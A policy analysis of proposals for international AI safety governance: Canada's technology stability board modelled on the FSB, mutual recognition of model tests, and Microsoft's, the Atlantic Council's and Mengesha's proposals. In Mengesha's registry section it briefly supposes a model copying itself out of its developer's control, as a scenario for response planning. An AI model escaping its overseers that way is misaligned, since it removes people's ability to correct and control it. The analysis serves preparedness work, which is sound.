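The Call for Control asked UN members to explore a new international institution but did not design one. Canada has a more specific proposal, a "technology stability board" similar to the body that coordinates financial regulation for the G20. Less ambitiously, governments could accept each other's tests, so that a developer would not need a separate evaluation for every market.

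### Canada's technology stability board

Prime Minister Mark Carney compared an AI standards body to the Financial Stability Board (FSB) at the Evian summit in June and returned to the idea in mid-September. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, then took it to other governments. He convened a meeting of "like-minded ministers" on 18 September, according to the Cabinet Office, and discussed the board with his G7 counterparts on 22 September. The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026) reports that he also spoke to other G20 countries about AI safety on the 18th, probably at the same meeting.

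Solomon said in September that the board would evaluate models before their release. Carney has since suggested a more modest start to international cooperation. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen on 18 November, he proposed that countries develop ways to monitor AI and share lessons from incidents, according to an AFP report cited in EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026). A board would need scientists, secure computers and the developers' permission to evaluate unreleased models, whereas governments sharing lessons from incidents would mainly need a common reporting form and a safe way to send it.

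The board did not yet exist in early December. On 3 December, Solomon told reporters at a cybersecurity conference that something had to be set up very quickly, according to Karadeglija's *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* (2026). He and Carney were still promoting the idea abroad, and there was no sign of a budget, a start date or any founding member other than Canada. When reporters asked in September whether Canada was leading the effort, Solomon pointed to planned rules on chatbots and $150 million for Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI, as The Canadian Press reported in *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026), but neither would create an international board.

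### How the Financial Stability Board works

The G20 set up the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in 2009 to replace a weaker forum. Its members include finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the G20 and a few other financial centres, such as Hong Kong, Singapore and Switzerland. China and Russia are both members. The members decide by consensus.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) looks for risks that cross borders, coordinates the specialist committees that write most financial standards, and monitors whether countries adopt them, but it does not supervise any bank. The standards have no legal force until a national parliament or regulator turns them into rules. Members also agree to peer reviews, in which officials from other countries examine how well each member has kept its commitments and publish the findings.

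A bad review can embarrass a government and worry investors, but it carries no fine. In 2014, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, graded the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant" in a similar review. The EU kept some of the offending rules for years.

### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Frontier AI resembles banking in that a failure at one of a few large companies can hurt people in many countries. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), made this point in a letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors in August 2026, before their meeting in North Carolina. *AI-modellerna hotar finansiell stabilitet* (Colliander, 2026) reports that Bailey was concerned about frontier models' growing autonomy and problem-solving ability. He wrote that the risks "will not respect national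 borders", according to *New AI models pose risk to global financial system* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

Standards without legal force would also suit governments with very different AI laws. Peer review could be particularly useful. If a country had promised to test frontier models but given its institute no money or access, foreign reviewers could say so publicly. None of the autumn declarations provides for such reviews.

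The comparison with the FSB is weaker on powers. When the G20 created the FSB, most of its members already had regulators that could inspect a bank's accounts and order it to raise more capital. The FSB only had to coordinate them. Most AI institutes have no such powers, so a board made up of them would coordinate requests to companies. Solomon's version of the board would also evaluate models before release, which is more like inspecting a bank than setting standards for inspectors, and the FSB has never inspected banks.

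Bank regulators also share a common measure, the capital ratio, which they can compare with an agreed minimum. A bank with €8 billion of its own capital and €100 billion of loans and other assets, adjusted for risk, has a ratio of 8%. But when the Basel Committee gave banks the same imaginary loans to assess in 2013, their assessments differed enough to move a 10% ratio by as much as two percentage points either way. Frontier AI has no equivalent ratio, and governments have not agreed on a single capability threshold.

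Financial standards take years to agree and apply. Regulators settled the main post-crisis capital rules in 2010 and gave banks until 2019 to meet them in full. A board that worked at that speed would write rules for models that developers had already replaced. It would probably do better to set durable requirements, such as who may test a model and what a report must contain, and leave the individual tests to technical bodies.

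### How mutual recognition works

Mutual recognition could begin before an international board exists. Two authorities first agree on test standards, including what a test should measure, how testers should run it and what they should report. An accreditation body then checks that each tester has the skills, equipment and independence to follow those standards. After that, each authority accepts reports from the other's accredited testers, refusing them only on grounds both agreed in advance.

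Under a mutual recognition agreement that took effect in 2017, the EU and the United States can rely on each other's inspections of medicine factories instead of sending their own inspectors. The United States did not finish assessing the inspectorates of all 28 countries then in the EU until July 2019, even though drug inspection was a much more mature field than AI testing is now.

Mutual recognition applies to test evidence, so the authorities do not need the same legal duties. A regulator can accept a foreign laboratory's measurements as correct and still decide for itself what to allow.

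### Following one test from London to Brussels

Suppose Britain's AISI tests an American developer's unreleased model on 200 hacking tasks with its safeguards switched off, and the model solves 90 of them. The developer has signed the EU's code of practice, which generally calls for independent evaluators, and sends the British report to the EU's AI Office.

The developer can already submit such a report as evidence, but the AI Office decides how much weight to give it. Under a recognition agreement, the AI Office would have to accept the result unless an agreed ground for refusal applied.

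| | What London would provide | What Brussels would check | Possible ground for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The tasks, prompts, number of attempts and scoring method | Whether the test follows the agreed method and measures the right risk | The developer offers a hacking test as evidence about manipulation |
| Tester | Proof of accreditation, security arrangements and relevant terms of the contract with the developer | Whether the testers were competent and free to report bad news | The developer could veto findings |
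| Model | The exact version and settings | Whether it is the model the developer will sell in the EU | The developer retrained the model after the test |
| Result | The score, its margin of error and access to the logs | Whether a sample of the tasks gives similar results | London withholds evidence that Brussels needs |

A body considering AISI for accreditation would want proof that AISI's new restrictions on test agents work, given the incident AISI disclosed in August 2026.

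To check the result, the AI Office reruns 40 of the 200 tasks. According to London's logs, the model solved 18 of those 40 there, but it solves only 10 in Brussels. It fails eight tasks that it solved in London and solves none that it failed there. Chance would produce a split that lopsided only about once in 128 times, so the two offices compare their methods and discover that the AI Office left the safeguards on. With them off, the model solves 17 of the 40. It fails two that it solved in London and solves one that it failed there, which could easily be chance. The AI Office can now accept the British score after repeating a fifth of the work.

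Even if the European regulator fully trusts the test, it still has to decide whether a model that solves 45% of the tasks is safe enough for the European market, and it might ask for stronger safeguards. The developer would also need other evidence on biological weapons, loss of control and manipulation, which the European code covers.

Mutual recognition of tests would be legally awkward. The 2020 trade agreement between Britain and the EU contains no general mutual recognition of product testing. The AI Act allows the EU to approve foreign bodies to certify high-risk systems if it has an agreement with their country, but frontier models do not go through that kind of certification because their developers are responsible for evaluating them. The simplest option might be a working arrangement between the AI Office and AISI, though it would give companies less certainty than a treaty.

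Mutual recognition would also be rather one-sided, because a British report could help a company meet a European duty, but Britain has no equivalent duty that a European report could satisfy. The EU would mainly gain access to AISI's expertise, while developers would have another reason to let AISI test their models.

### Microsoft's case for compulsory tests

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) goes further than most developers' proposals. Microsoft argues that governments should be required to test the most advanced models before release, with internal evaluations and independent testers providing further checks. It also wants legislators to authorize governments in advance to impose stronger measures as risks grow, up to restricting access to computing power.

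Microsoft wants governments to agree on test specifications, standards of evidence and qualifications for evaluators, and to hold joint exercises. The aim is "recognition of credible assessments where requirements and methods are equivalent". Microsoft also proposes common fields for incident reports, a point of contact in each country, and shared rules for "know your customer" checks, which would require companies to verify who is buying large amounts of computing power or access to risky capabilities.

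Microsoft has a large commercial stake in these proposals. It develops AI, rents computing power to other developers and is a major investor in OpenAI. A test that several governments accepted would save it time and money. Microsoft also asks governments to build on practices the industry has developed, which could give companies like Microsoft a large say in the standards. It accepts, however, that governments should keep authority over the requirements and important decisions. Some of the proposals would also cost Microsoft money, since a large cloud provider would have to do many of the customer checks.

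### The Atlantic Council's case for allied standards

Scott and Pan argue from American interests in their June 2026 brief, which is part of an Atlantic Council project on US leadership in AI and aims in part to counter Chinese influence. They argue that allies will avoid American technology if they fear Washington could use a "kill switch" to force a diplomatic agreement. They recommend that the United States write security standards with its allies and assure them that services will continue during geopolitical disputes. Eleven days after the brief came out, Washington cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models, which made the fear of a kill switch look reasonable.

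Scott and Pan ask the United States and Britain to share their test results, and also want a system through which allies could obtain and analyse findings in real time. They would add more countries to the International Network and use the Five Eyes for similar exchanges. Using both makes sense because the Network has more members and the Five Eyes can handle classified information, but France and Japan would still be excluded from the classified exchanges.

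### Mengesha's case for planning the response

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (March 2026), University of Amsterdam researcher Isaak Mengesha is more concerned with what happens after prevention fails. Mengesha argues that even very reliable safeguards will not stop everything. For example, if safeguards had a 99% chance of stopping each of 100 independent attacks, the chance that at least one got through would be about 63%.

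Preparing for such failures costs individual companies money, while the benefits go to everyone, so companies tend to prepare too little. Uncertainty makes this worse. Mengesha cites experiments in which people had to contribute to a common fund to avoid a disaster. Cooperation collapsed when they did not know how much would be enough.

Mengesha proposes a "Scenario Response Registry", run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's control. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan listing their triggers for action, the steps they would take and the resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. A good plan could help a company win public contracts, and a company that failed to carry out its plan might forfeit a financial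 bond.

Allied governments could use the same method, though Mengesha does not focus on them. Suppose Britain's plan for a stolen American model is to warn its hospitals within 24 hours of hearing from Washington. If the American plan does not include telling London, the two governments would find the problem by reading each other's plans before a theft. The registry could start with a few scenarios and would not require governments to agree on when a model is too dangerous. It is probably the easiest of the three proposals for allies to try soon, though a government might not follow its filed plan in a crisis.

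### What could stop these plans

Secrecy would make mutual recognition hardest for tests of the most dangerous AI abilities. The EU cannot check a biological-weapons test if Britain will not show it the questions. Governments could partly solve this by letting a few cleared specialists inspect the test in a secure room and report only whether it followed the agreed method. Bank supervisors already discuss confidential information about large international banks in small groups, and Britain and the EU could build on their existing agreement to protect each other's classified information. But if the developer's contract or an American secrecy rule forbids disclosure, the EU should be free to refuse the result.

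Mutual recognition could be unfair if only a few institutes can run advanced tests, because Britain might do the testing while everyone else accepts its results. Without recognition, though, smaller institutes may be worse off, since they would have to pay for every test themselves or go without. Rerunning 40 tasks costs much less than designing and running 200. A board could reserve places for visiting scientists on each test team and let smaller countries lead some of the peer reviews, which would help them build expertise.

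The absence of the United States is a more serious problem. According to EconoTimes, Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, said in February, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The US government was still rejecting any push to regulate AI when the Call for Control came out in September, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). A board without the United States would have no authority over the government that can cut off access to most of the leading models.

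Supporters can answer that American companies may take part even if their government does not, because they want to sell abroad. The Canadian Press's *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026) reported that the heads of some of the largest companies were calling for action that Trump opposed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Declaration. Allies could therefore begin with common test standards and leave a seat open for the United States. This would be worthwhile but would not protect anyone from another order like the one in June.

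A board would also depend on developers for access, as AISI does. A recommendation from an international board might not have persuaded Anthropic to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its launch. The best remedy is for at least some members to have legal powers. The European Commission can already demand access to a model to evaluate it, and it can appoint independent experts, in principle including British ones, to do the evaluation. That power is most useful once a company sells the model in the EU, so allies would still need voluntary agreements or new laws to see models earlier.

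A board limited to democracies would leave out China, whose developers make some of the strongest open-weight models. The FSB's membership suggests rivals can work together on technical standards. But a description of how to defeat a model's safeguards could help a hostile intelligence service far more than a bank's capital ratio could. Governments could discuss incident definitions and basic safety practices with China while keeping sensitive results among allies. They can also test China's open-weight models without its permission, as Britain and the United States did with Kimi K3.

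Carney seems to want China involved to some extent. Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’* (2026) reports that he called the lack of global AI governance an "enormous risk" at the Shenzhen summit. He had met President Xi Jinping the day before. According to the Canadian account of the meeting, they would strengthen cooperation on AI governance, but the account included no organisation or timetable.

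### Britain's G20 presidency

Britain will chair the G20 in 2027, and Prime Minister Burnham told the UN General Assembly in September that AI would be central to its presidency. The British government wants to pursue shared principles and standards there, and its plans go beyond testing. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, has said that the risks have grown and that countries must build up their defences (Stan, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*).

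The G20 would be a natural place to launch a technology stability board, because it created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) and a British official already chairs that body. The timing also fits a request from UN secretary-general António Guterres, who in November asked governments to establish a framework with independent oversight by next year (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026).

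The G20 works by consensus, so the United States or China could block a board with real authority. Britain would have a better chance of getting agreement on common terms for incidents or basic standards for test reports. Canada could take its plan to the G7 instead, but the United States is due to chair that group in 2027. If Washington still objects, Canada may have to start the board with a smaller group of willing countries, much as France did with the Paris Declaration.
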